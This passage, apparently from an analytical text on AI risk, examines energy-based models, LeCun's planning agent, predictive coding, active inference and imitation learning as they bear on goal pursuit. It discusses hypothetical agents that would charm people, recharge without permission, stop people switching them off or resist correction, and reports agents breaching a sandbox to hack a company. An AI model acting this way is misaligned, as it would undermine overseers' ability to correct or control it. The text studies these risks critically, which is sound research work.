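Other ways of training energy-based models do have a fixed loss, such as *equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017. The network first settles into a low-energy state with only its input fixed. A weak force of strength β then pulls the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each weight changes in proportion to the rise in the product of the activities of the two units it connects, divided by β. This update uses only local information, but it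 approximates gradient descent on an ordinary loss when β is small. For example, let the energy be ½y² − wxy, which is lowest at y = wx, and suppose that w and x are both 1 and the right answer is 2. The network settles at y = 1, and then at 1.09 when β is 0.1. The product xy has risen by 0.09, which gives an update of 0.91. Gradient descent on half the squared error would give 1, and the two agree as β shrinks to zero.

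### Finding an answer by minimization

However we train an energy-based model, it has an explicit objective when it runs, which is to minimize the energy. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru et al., 2025) applies this to predicting text and images. An ordinary language model computes probabilities for the next token in a single pass. An Energy-Based Transformer takes the preceding text and a candidate set of probabilities, and returns an energy that is lower the better they fit. It starts with a random candidate, calculates how small changes to it would affect the energy, and adjusts it to lower the energy. It repeats this until the energy stops falling, so it can take more steps on a harder prediction.

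Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check a path through a maze than to find one, and a model that has learned to check paths in small mazes may also be able to check them in larger ones.

Gladstone and colleagues compared these energy-based models with an improved version of the standard transformer. The energy-based models' performance improved up to 35% faster as data, computation, the number of layers and other resources increased. On language tasks, they also gained 29% more from extra computation at the time of use. They removed noise from images better than a diffusion transformer (a standard design for generating images), with 99% fewer passes through the network. Extra computation at the time of use helped most on data that differed most from the training data.

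These results are promising, but they mostly concern how fast performance improves, not whether energy-based models match the best language models. When Gladstone and colleagues wrote, no large, general-purpose energy-based model was publicly known. They attributed this to slow and unstable training.

An Energy-Based Transformer is an optimizer even by the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but it searches only over predictions and scores them by how well they fit the preceding text. The search does not include ways to make the world more predictable, so it does not give the model goals about lasting states of the world.

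### What the label leaves open

Dai and Du's survey treats energy-based modelling as a way to describe most of machine learning. Standard language models, diffusion models, generative adversarial networks and many planning methods all fit the description. They differ in the energy they define, how they search it or sample from it, and how they learn it.

The description fits so widely partly because every predictor has an energy function. If a program returns f(x), we can define the energy of an answer y as the squared distance between y and f(x). The answer with the lowest energy is then f(x), which the program can compute without searching. The temperature table from the first section minimizes an energy in this sense. We can't learn anything about what a system does from the fact that it has an energy function, just as we can't from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour.

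It is more informative to ask whether the search happens during training or when the system runs. Dai and Du compare two ways to get better answers from a trained model using a *verifier*, a program that scores answers. We can generate many answers each time and keep the one that scores best, or we can train the model further so that it produces high-scoring answers directly. Both methods optimize for the verifier's score, but the second does so during training. A system may therefore do very little searching when it runs and still be the result of a lot of optimization.

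### When the energy scores plans

An energy-based model becomes a planner if the configurations are sequences of actions and the energy depends on their predicted results. Energies can be added, so designers can combine an energy for physically possible movements with others for reaching a destination and avoiding obstacles. Dai and Du point out that designers don't have to train a separate model for each combination.

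Suppose a delivery robot picks the route with the lowest energy, where energy is the route's length in metres, plus 20 if it crosses a flower bed. If the path around the bed is 15 metres longer, the robot goes around. If someone locks a gate and the path becomes 30 metres longer, the robot crosses the flowers, even if nobody has ever shown it either route.

Such a system satisfies the search premise by design, within the limits of what it can predict and how well it can search. It is also retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because replacing the destination redirects the whole search. The system settles on a plan, and carrying out that plan may change the world a great deal, so the fact that it settles is not reassuring.

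The flower bed also illustrates a problem with safety rules written as energies. The rule worked only as long as breaking it added more energy than following it. Dai and Du note that combining energies depends on how accurate each one is and on their relative sizes. A large enough penalty would have kept the robot off the flowers, but only if the robot could recognize a flower bed.

### LeCun's objective-driven agent

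In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes building general-purpose agents on this principle. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop such systems.

The agent's *world model* predicts what would happen after a given sequence of actions. A cost module scores each predicted state with a single number, again called an energy, which represents the agent's discomfort. This number has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed function that designers write, and might be high when the battery is low or people nearby are in pain. The *critic* learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost.

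To choose an action, the agent starts with a proposed sequence of actions, predicts the results and calculates the total cost. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can work out how small changes to each action would affect the cost and adjust the sequence to lower it. It then carries out the first action or first few, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*.

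LeCun wants agents of this kind to cope with situations they have never met. A self-driving system trained by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast will make it skid. A person who understands a little physics can predict the skid and slow down the first time.

The design satisfies most of the premises of the expected-utility argument. The agent finds new means by planning, and its costs depend on the state of the world. According to LeCun, its ultimate goal is to minimize intrinsic cost "over the long run". With the sign of the cost reversed, this is close to maximizing expected utility, although the agent may find only a fairly good plan and another module can adjust the cost from task to task. Survival and resources are also useful to an agent that minimizes costs far into the future. The case for its safety therefore has to rest on giving it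 a cost that matches what people want, which would make the misfit premise false.

LeCun thinks designers can do this. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. The intrinsic cost can include limits on behaviour as well as goals. For example, breaking hard-coded rules would raise it, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The agent can't change this cost through learning, which LeCun intends as protection against gradual drift towards bad behaviour.

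LeCun also considers prediction a safety feature. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. Prediction can help an agent avoid harm if its cost function penalizes that harm, but it also helps an agent pursue a bad goal.

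LeCun often compares AI with aviation. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes his view that AI with built-in guardrails is very unlikely to cause major harm if engineers build it properly. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that developing AI under suitable safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI will improve gradually in many areas, so no system able to dominate humanity will suddenly appear.

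That month he gave a similar account of recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable", and he blamed badly designed *sandboxes*, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

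If LeCun is right about these agents, his explanation is a reason not to rely on a well-specified objective. The agents did what their developers asked and still caused harm, because the request left out something the developers cared about. An agent that minimizes its cost more reliably would be no safer in such a case. Better sandboxes would help, but they are separate from the design of the objective.

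LeCun describes the 2022 paper as a position paper that sets out a vision. His statements about safety are claims about how a future system would behave, and he chairs a company that is building it.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write a suitable intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests including terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery and realizes that people might not recharge it has a reason to charm them into recharging it, or to find a way to recharge itself without permission. Terms for pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain control.

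Removing these three terms would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to keep running and acquire resources.

LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. The paper doesn't specify how to compute this, so Byrnes imagines one way. People rate video frames for whether someone is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Designers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously, might get a nearly perfect score.

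Such a system can go wrong when the frozen network has to judge situations unlike any that people rated, or when the critic has to estimate the costs of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Ordinary machine learning also struggles with unfamiliar inputs, but here the agent is searching for low costs, so it tends to find the errors. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts to edit its own, and discovers that certain textures make the frozen network give extremely good scores. If people then want to switch the film off, the agent has a reason to stop them.

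One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the first problem less severe, but people would then have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of those states may change, while the cost module that reads them has to stay the same.

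Another possible remedy is to penalize plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning or inventing much, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Byrnes leaves open whether the problem can be solved. People have selfish drives and are still often kind, so some set of innate drives can produce kindness, though perhaps only together with a human body and upbringing. The design also has an advantage over language models, because engineers know which part predicts the world and which part evaluates it, and can inspect or change each separately.

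Byrnes seems right about the main point, because a cost that can't change preserves its designers' mistakes as well as keeping the agent from drifting away from what they wrote. The comparison with aviation is weak for a similar reason. Engineers can test a wing against the forces they expect because nothing in the aircraft searches for the ones they forgot. But a planner searches through unusual plans and favours those that its guardrails wrongly rate as safe.

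LeCun's strongest reply is that progress will be gradual, so engineers can find and fix bad cost terms in weak agents before anyone builds strong ones. This would catch many mistakes, but it could miss those that appear only in stronger agents. A robot that can plan only a few seconds ahead will respond to a low battery by driving to its charger, and will pass any test of that cost term. Only a robot that can also predict how people will react to what it says could work out that charming them would lower the cost too.

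## Predictive processing and active inference

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain learns by predicting its input. Its best-known algorithm, *predictive coding*, is closely related to energy-based models. The energy is the total squared prediction error, which the network lowers both when it interprets an input and when it learns.

In the usual account of vision, each layer of the brain's visual system predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest layer predicts the signals from the eyes. Errors travel upwards, and the higher layers change their activity until their predictions fit better. For example, someone who mistakes a coat on a chair for a person predicts a face at the top. The missing face produces an error, and the interpretation changes to a coat.

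### Squared errors and their weights

Suppose someone believes that a room is at about 20 °C, and a thermometer reads 24 °C. If both sources have Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, with a variance of 4 for the prior belief and 1 for the thermometer, the best estimate x minimizes

F(x) = ½·[(24 − x)²/1 + (x − 20)²/4].

The minimum is at x = 23.2, closer to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer is more reliable. Here the two weighted errors, 0.8/1 and 3.2/4, are equal in size and opposite in direction. Each error is weighted by its *precision*, the reciprocal of its variance.

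A predictive coding network has one such term for each layer:

F = ½ Σ (xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₋₁))²/σₗ².

Here xₗ is the activity of layer l, Wₗ contains the weights that predict xₗ from the neighbouring layer, f is a fixed function and σₗ² is the variance. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula, up to constants, from a model in which each layer equals its prediction plus Gaussian noise.

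To train a network to give correct answers, researchers usually make the predictions run from input to output. They fix the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer, and let the activity of the layers in between settle. Then they change every weight slightly to reduce the remaining errors. The update for a weight needs only the error at one end and the activity at the other, so the rule is local.

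Take a chain with one hidden unit h and two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1. The input is 1 and the correct answer is 2, so

F = ½(h − w₁)² + ½(2 − w₂h)².

The hidden unit settles at 1.5, halfway between the value that the input predicts and the value that would produce the right answer. Both errors are then 0.5. Multiplying each error by the activity that feeds into it gives an update of 0.5 for w₁ and 0.75 for w₂.

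Predictive coding learns by explicitly minimizing an objective, F. Once h has settled, F equals L/(1 + w₂²), where L = ½(2 − w₁w₂)² is the ordinary squared-error loss. The updates follow the downhill slope of L/(1 + w₂²) exactly, so the rule passes the symmetry test.

But the trained network does not need to search for anything when people use it. Millidge and colleagues prove that if nobody fixes the output, the network settles on the same activities an ordinary network would compute in a single pass, and all the errors are zero.

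### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

Backpropagation would change both weights in the example by 1. Predictive coding gives different updates because the hidden unit moves before the weights change. We can make the two methods agree by limiting the effect of that movement:

| Method | Update to w₁ | Update to w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive coding | 0.5 | 0.75 |
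| Predictive coding, output error weighted by 0.01 (updates divided by 0.01) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the correct answer pulls only weakly on the hidden unit, so it stays near its original value of 1. In the fourth, the network keeps using its original predictions while the hidden unit settles. Even without either change, the network agrees with backpropagation at the first moment of settling if h starts at 1, because the initial movement of h is proportional to the error that backpropagation would send to it.

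*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021) questions how relevant the fixed-prediction result is to the brain. With a step size of 1, the modified algorithm performs the same operations as backpropagation, so it may be no more biologically plausible. Without the modification, predictive coding still learns but does not approximate backpropagation accurately.

*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that the two gradients also become close in linear networks that are much wider than they are deep. If the weights are scaled so that learning stays stable as the networks grow, the relative difference between the gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. In the example, the factor 1 + w₂² was 2. With this scaling, the corresponding factor approaches 1 in very wide networks,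 and F approaches the ordinary loss.

The experiments also showed close agreement in nonlinear networks, including small transformers, as long as the activities had time to settle. This is interesting for neuroscience because the cortex has about six layers and each neuron has thousands of connections. But the experiments covered only 100 training steps, and the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 steps of settling for each update.

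Predictive coding can also reach the same kind of solution as backpropagation through different updates. Millidge and colleagues prove that, if settling never raises the ordinary loss, learning ends at a point where the slope of that loss is zero. In their experiments on handwritten digits, predictive coding was as accurate as backpropagation, even though its updates remained quite different from backpropagation's throughout training.

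Nobody has yet used predictive coding to train a leading AI system. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports competitive results on simple tasks with networks of more than 100 layers, but says that large image datasets remain a challenge and large language models an even greater one. Innocenti and colleagues note that predictive coding has shown a clear potential advantage in only one setting, where it escapes flat regions of the loss faster, and that this setting becomes unstable as networks get wider and deeper. In wide networks where predictive coding is stable, it does nearly the same thing as backpropagation.

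### Variational free energy

Squared error is a special case of a more general quantity. Suppose a system has a model p of how hidden states s of the world produce observations o, and holds beliefs q about the current state. Its *variational free energy* is

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The *divergence* D(q ‖ p) is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when they are equal. The last term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise.

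For example, suppose a robot assigns a 20% probability to rain overnight. Its model gives a 90% chance of a wet lawn if it rained and a 10% chance if it did not, so the overall probability of a wet lawn is 0.26. If the robot observes a wet lawn but keeps its old belief, F is 1.86. If it updates the probability of rain to the correct value of 69%, F falls to 1.35. This equals the surprise, −ln 0.26, so no change of belief can reduce F further.

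The robot could get a lower value by drying the lawn. The model gives a dry lawn a probability of 0.74, so the surprise would fall to 0.30. A system can reduce its prediction errors through perception, by changing its beliefs to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its beliefs. *Active inference* is the theory that living things do both, and that one quantity accounts for perception and action.

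The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalized this into the *free energy principle*, which holds that anything that maintains itself against disruption can be described as minimizing variational free energy. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the human cortex makes predictions and learns from its errors. He objects that the general principle is a tautology, as its supporters also acknowledge. Anything we can derive from it also follows from the assumption that the system maintains itself.

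Byrnes doubts that this tautology is useful, though some tautologies are, such as mathematical theorems. We could describe a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. An engineer who instead thinks of it as an ordinary feedback system can easily work out what will happen if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater does. Talking about predictions makes this harder and obscures the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which really does compute something about the future.

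*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that none of Byrnes's objections justifies abandoning the principle. It separately concedes that active inference cannot be a fully general theory of agency, but compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful within its limits.

Byrnes's objection is important for AI safety. If the principle applies to bacteria, thermostats and people, then we can predict almost nothing about what an AI system will do from the fact that it minimizes free energy. To predict the system's behavior, we need to know what its model contains and how it chooses actions.

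### The dark-room problem

If a system acts only to avoid surprise, its best strategy seems to be to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing would happen, so its predictions would always be right. People and animals don't live like this, and the *dark-room problem* is to explain why.

The usual reply is that a creature's model includes expectations about its own body. An animal expects to be fed, warm and hydrated, so a dark room becomes very surprising once the animal gets hungry. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), Kiefer describes the preferred observations in active inference as representing the range of states a living thing must stay within to survive.

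This solves the problem, but it changes the meaning of "expect". A starving animal has good reason to predict that it will still be hungry in an hour. If it looks for food because it "expects" to be full, then this expectation is a goal. Byrnes similarly points out that we can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. In practice, many active inference programs use separate probability distributions for the system's predictions and its preferences.

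Planning requires a further quantity, because the system has not yet made the observations that its plans would lead to. Active inference ranks each plan π by its *expected free energy*:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[information gain].

Here p̃(o) is the preferred probability of an observation, and E is the average over what the system predicts would happen under the plan. The information gain is the divergence between the system's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation and before it. The system chooses plans with a low G, so it favours plans that it expects to produce preferred observations or information about the hidden state. The information gain gives the system another reason to leave the dark room, at least if it is uncertain about what is outside.

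The first part looks like expected utility, with ln p̃(o) as the utility of each observation. But the information gain can change which plan scores best.

### Preferences written as probabilities

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives a warm room probability 0.9 and a cold room probability 0.1. Plan A makes the room warm 90% of the time, and plan B always makes it warm. We can reasonably score each plan by how far its distribution of outcomes diverges from the preferred one, or by its expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability.

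| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the preference (lower is better) | 0 | 0.105 |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | −0.325 | −0.105 |
| Entropy of the outcomes | 0.325 | 0 |

Plan A matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its divergence is zero. Plan B's divergence is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, because it makes warmth more likely than the preferred distribution does. But Plan B has the higher expected utility. Warm has a utility of ln 0.9 = −0.105 and cold has a utility of ln 0.1 = −2.303, so even a small chance of cold lowers expected utility substantially.

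The difference is due to *entropy*, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are:

divergence = −(expected utility) − entropy.

An agent that minimizes divergence therefore maximizes expected utility plus entropy. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) trace the exploratory behaviour of such agents to the entropy term. They suggest that this term could also explain *probability matching*, which psychologists have observed in people. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more.

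The two scores agree when the preference is sharply peaked. In this example, plan B has the lower divergence once the preferred probability of warmth rises above about 96%. At 99.9%, B's divergence is 0.001 and A's is 0.367. The scores also agree when the plans have equally spread-out outcomes, because the entropy term is then the same for each.

With expected free energy, the agent's choice also depends on why it would observe cold. Suppose that under plan A the room is cold a tenth of the time and the thermometer is perfect. The agent then learns the state of the room from each reading. Plan A's information gain is 0.325, which exactly cancels its expected utility of −0.325, so its G is 0 and the agent prefers it to B, whose G is 0.105. If instead the room is always warm under plan A and a faulty thermometer reads "cold" a tenth of the time, the readings carry no information. A's G is then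 0.325, and the agent chooses B.

Such agents are an exception to the coherence premise. An agent that minimizes divergence prefers plan A to certain warmth, and prefers certain warmth to certain cold, which has a divergence of 2.303. Plan A is a gamble between warmth and cold. No expected-utility maximizer can strictly prefer a gamble to all of its possible outcomes, because the gamble's value is an average of theirs. The preference for A therefore violates the independence axiom.

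It is also hard to act on consistently. Suppose the agent chooses A, the room turns out cold, and someone offers to heat it. If the agent now compares certain cold with certain warmth, it accepts. Its room then ends up warm every time, just as under plan B, so any extra money it paid for A was wasted.

This exception does little to reduce the risk, because a designer who wants a machine to finish a job reliably will give it a sharply peaked preference for the job being finished. The machine will then choose nearly the same plans as an expected-utility maximizer.

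### The missing derivation

Supporters of active inference often argue that minimizing expected free energy follows from the free energy principle, because a system that minimizes free energy now must also minimize the free energy it expects in the future. If this were right, curiosity would follow from self-maintenance, and designers would not have to add it separately.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley show that the most natural extension of variational free energy to future observations discourages exploration, because information gain has the opposite sign from the one it has in expected free energy. Expected free energy is a different quantity that includes a reward for information, so it does not follow from this extension.

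Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* when they looked for one definition that would yield all four versions of expected free energy used in publications on active inference. One candidate adds the divergence between predicted and preferred observations to the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in each state. All four versions follow from it, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified it. The other candidate measures the divergence between predicted and preferred *states* instead. It has a justification, but only two versions follow from it.

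Even the first candidate restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose a thermometer gives the right reading 60% of the time, and the agent prefers it to read "warm" 80% of the time. A room that is always warm would produce that reading only 60% of the time. To match the preference, the room would have to be warm with probability 2 and cold with probability −1, which is impossible. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs can avoid the problem by defining preferences over either states or observations, but not both. However, the two kinds of program may not be equivalent.

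Adding "epistemic priors" to the model restores the link, because minimizing expected free energy can then be rewritten as minimizing variational free energy, as Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. This is useful for building planners, but it makes the preference for information an assumption of the model. Designers of an active inference agent therefore choose its objective, as other designers do, and can't appeal to the free energy principle to show that the choice is safe.

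### Whether prediction makes a system safe

There is nonetheless a philosophical argument that predictive processing would make the alignment problem much easier. A system that learns and acts to reduce its prediction errors, and that learns from human behaviour, would come to predict that it will behave as people do. Most people value others and avoid harming them, and nobody has taken over the world, so attempting a takeover would be extremely surprising to such a system. It would therefore acquire roughly human morals, whatever motives it started with. Another part of the argument is that developers will probably build general AI this way, perhaps because the brain already works like this.

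The argument is plausible for a system whose only aim is to match a record of human behaviour. But then the safety comes from the record, and any method of imitation would be equally safe. Such a system would also be of limited use, since people want advanced AI to do things that no person has done. A fast, cheap copy of a good engineer would still be valuable, but developers would have a constant incentive to aim for more.

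The argument's main weakness is that predictive processing doesn't specify what the system compares to calculate its errors. If it compares predicted with actual human behaviour, it imitates. If it compares the current state of the world with a desired state, it pursues a goal, and the designer can choose almost any goal. Active inference programs for controlling machines make the second comparison. The same architecture can therefore serve good or bad ends, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis, so the argument doesn't weaken the misfit premise.

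Active inference can serve as a formal description of instrumental convergence. Over a long future, an agent can lower its expected free energy by learning to predict better, planning further ahead and keeping its surroundings within its preferred range. It can do none of this after someone switches it off. Kiefer describes a close connection with *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. An agent that maximizes empowerment keeps its options open. If the agent prefers no outcome over any other, minimizing expected free energy amounts to maximizing information gain, which is closely related to empowerment.

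Minimizing free energy is not equivalent to seeking power. How strongly an agent seeks power depends on its preferences and on how far ahead it plans, and the free energy formula specifies neither. An agent that prefers a warm room and plans five minutes ahead, for example, needs little more than a heater.

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes the strongest recent claim for the safety of active inference. Wen proposes a hierarchy of language-model agents that record their beliefs and preferences separately in ordinary language, so that people could read both. Human values enter at the top and pass down to the agents below, and a lower agent's errors could not spread without approval from above. Wen also argues that a drive to minimize surprise makes a system cautious and responsive to correction.

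The proposal is a design and reports no experiments. Wen expects instrumental convergence to emerge in it, including self-preservation and competition for resources. Separating beliefs from preferences is an advantage if the written preferences actually determine what the system does, but Wen acknowledges that language may be less transparent than it looks. The claim about correction is harder to accept, because being corrected would surprise a system that expected to carry on, and the system could reduce that surprise either by accepting the correction or by preventing it. Which option has the lower expected free energy depends on the system's preferences.

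### When predictions change what they predict

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models, which learn to predict text, differ less from active inference agents than they seem to. A model's outputs affect the world when people publish them, follow its plans or connect it to other software. Some of these effects appear in text that later models learn from. The difference in 2023, according to the paper, was that language models lacked a fast loop from their actions back to their perceptions.

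They describe three ways developers might close this loop, from loosest to tightest. A model's published text could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or a model could keep updating its weights from its own outputs and users' responses. As the loop tightens, they expect models to become more self-aware, much as someone watching dozens of security camera feeds could pick themselves out by waving a hand. They also expect models to develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends this.

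Whether that drive appears depends on the learning rule as well as the loop. Suppose a widely read model forecasts the probability p that petrol stations will run dry, and drivers who see a high forecast rush to fill up, making the true probability of a shortage 0.2 + 0.6p. Ordinary training compares each forecast with what happened and moves p towards the observed frequency. It settles at p = 0.5, where the forecast matches the true probability and the average squared error is 0.25.

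If the model forecast a shortage with certainty, one would happen 80% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.20. A forecast of 0 would have the same average error. The honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest average error because it makes the outcome as uncertain as possible. A system that took its own influence into account would therefore give an extreme forecast and cause panic or complacency. Ordinary training doesn't favor extreme forecasts in this way, because it treats the outcomes as fixed data and leaves out the forecast's effect on them. Hebb's rule similarly leaves out a neuron's effect on its own input when the neuron's output turns a camera.

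In a related point about the brain, Byrnes argues that a system can observe the correct answer after a failed prediction and see in which direction it was wrong, but a failed action doesn't reveal which other action would have been better. Learning to change the world therefore takes a different algorithm, such as reinforcement learning, even if one equation covers both prediction and action.

Kulveit and colleagues are right that a closed loop makes self-fulfilling predictions possible, but a drive to produce them requires additional selection or training pressure, which developers could introduce by accident. If they released several forecasting models and kept whichever had the lowest error in use, they would select for extreme, self-fulfilling forecasts. Rewarding a model for accuracy measured after its forecasts have taken effect would do the same.

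By late 2026, a language model working as an agent closes the loop between action and observation within a single task. It runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. A model's outputs can also affect later training, because text written by models is now common on the web and developers can train new versions on records of use, but these effects reach the weights only after a delay. The third route, updating the weights during use, is the least developed, since most models' weights stay fixed while people use them. Agents also learn from the results of their actions during reinforcement learning, but the reward there is mainly for completing tasks. It gives them a reason to change the world in whatever way completes the task, but no particular reason to make the world more predictable.

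## Learning by imitation

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. Developers record the situations a demonstrator met and the action they took in each, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. The network gives every available action a probability, and the loss is the *cross-entropy*:

L(θ) = −(average of ln p(a|s; θ)).

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action that the demonstrator took in it, and θ is the network's weights.

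Suppose a driver reached the same junction ten times, turning left seven times and right three times. The loss at this junction is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives "left" a probability of 0.7. Giving each direction 0.5 raises the loss to 0.69. Giving "left" a probability of 1 makes it infinite, even if left is the faster route, because the network then gives zero probability to a turn the driver made. The loss measures only how well the network matches the driver, whether or not the driver chose well.

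Pretraining a language model is behavioural cloning on a huge scale. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Much other machine learning is imitation too, as Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016). Object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy human translators.

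So the learning rule has an objective, and gradient descent on it passes the symmetry test. The loss reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities match the demonstrator's. It also scores each action separately and treats the situations as fixed data, so it doesn't reward an action for making later situations easier to predict. We can't infer from these properties alone what the trained imitator will do when it acts on its own.

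### Errors that compound

An imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets next. Recordings of a careful driver contain almost no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. If the imitator drifts slightly, it reaches a situation it knows less about, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake.

Suppose the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones, and a trip has T steps. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that if each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1, the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the driver's by at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, it takes 4.9 wrong steps on average. If the imitator were as accurate in the situations it gets itself into as in the recorded ones, the average would be εT, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the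 trip would double this average but quadruple the limit εT².

One remedy is to let the imitator drive, ask the human driver what they would have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. The total error then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the car can easily recover from a single mistake. However, the method assumes that the car can crash during training and start again.

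*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave the first formal results for an imitator whose environment never resets. The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator that are plausible given what it has seen. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead. For example, if the list has two models, and one assigns 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to swerving while the other assigns 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.2.

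As long as the correct model is among those the imitator considers, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, while the requests for help become rarer. The imitator's calculation is far too large to carry out in practice, so a real system would have to approximate it and would lose the guarantee.

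Compounding errors usually make an imitator incompetent rather than making it pursue a goal. But they also lead it into situations where its training gives us no reason to expect it to behave like a human.

### Beating the demonstrators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training a model to predict human text does not limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, because prediction can require abilities that the writer did not need. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8633. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets 8633 first, so it has to find the factors to predict what follows, and factoring is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. The argument matters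 for AI risk because people who hope that imitators will be safe often assume that they will be no more capable than the people they copy.

Yudkowsky is right that predicting a writer perfectly is harder than being that writer, but the same is true of predicting almost anything. To predict every move of a mediocre chess player, we would need to know exactly which blunders the player will make, which the player doesn't need to know. We can infer that training could push a model's abilities beyond those of the writers, but not how far it will. Learning to factor large numbers would barely lower the loss, because few documents contain lists of large numbers with their prime factors. A model that has learned to factor still uses this ability to write what a person would have written.

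An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose three experts each answer 60% of questions correctly, make mistakes independently, and never give the same wrong answer. A good imitator of the group gives each expert's answer a third of the probability, so it is right 60% of the time if it samples from these probabilities.

Developers can change how a model samples by lowering its *temperature* τ. The model then picks each answer in proportion to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 become 0.8 and 0.2. Near zero, the model always picks the likeliest answer. In our example, that answer is correct whenever at least two experts are right, which happens for 64.8% of questions. For another 28.8%, only one expert is right, the three answers tie, and the model picks the right one a third of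 the time. This brings its overall accuracy to 74.4%. If all three experts made the same mistakes, its accuracy would stay at 60%.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of improvement in chess. A transformer trained only on game transcripts sometimes played better than every player in the data. The paper also proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible.

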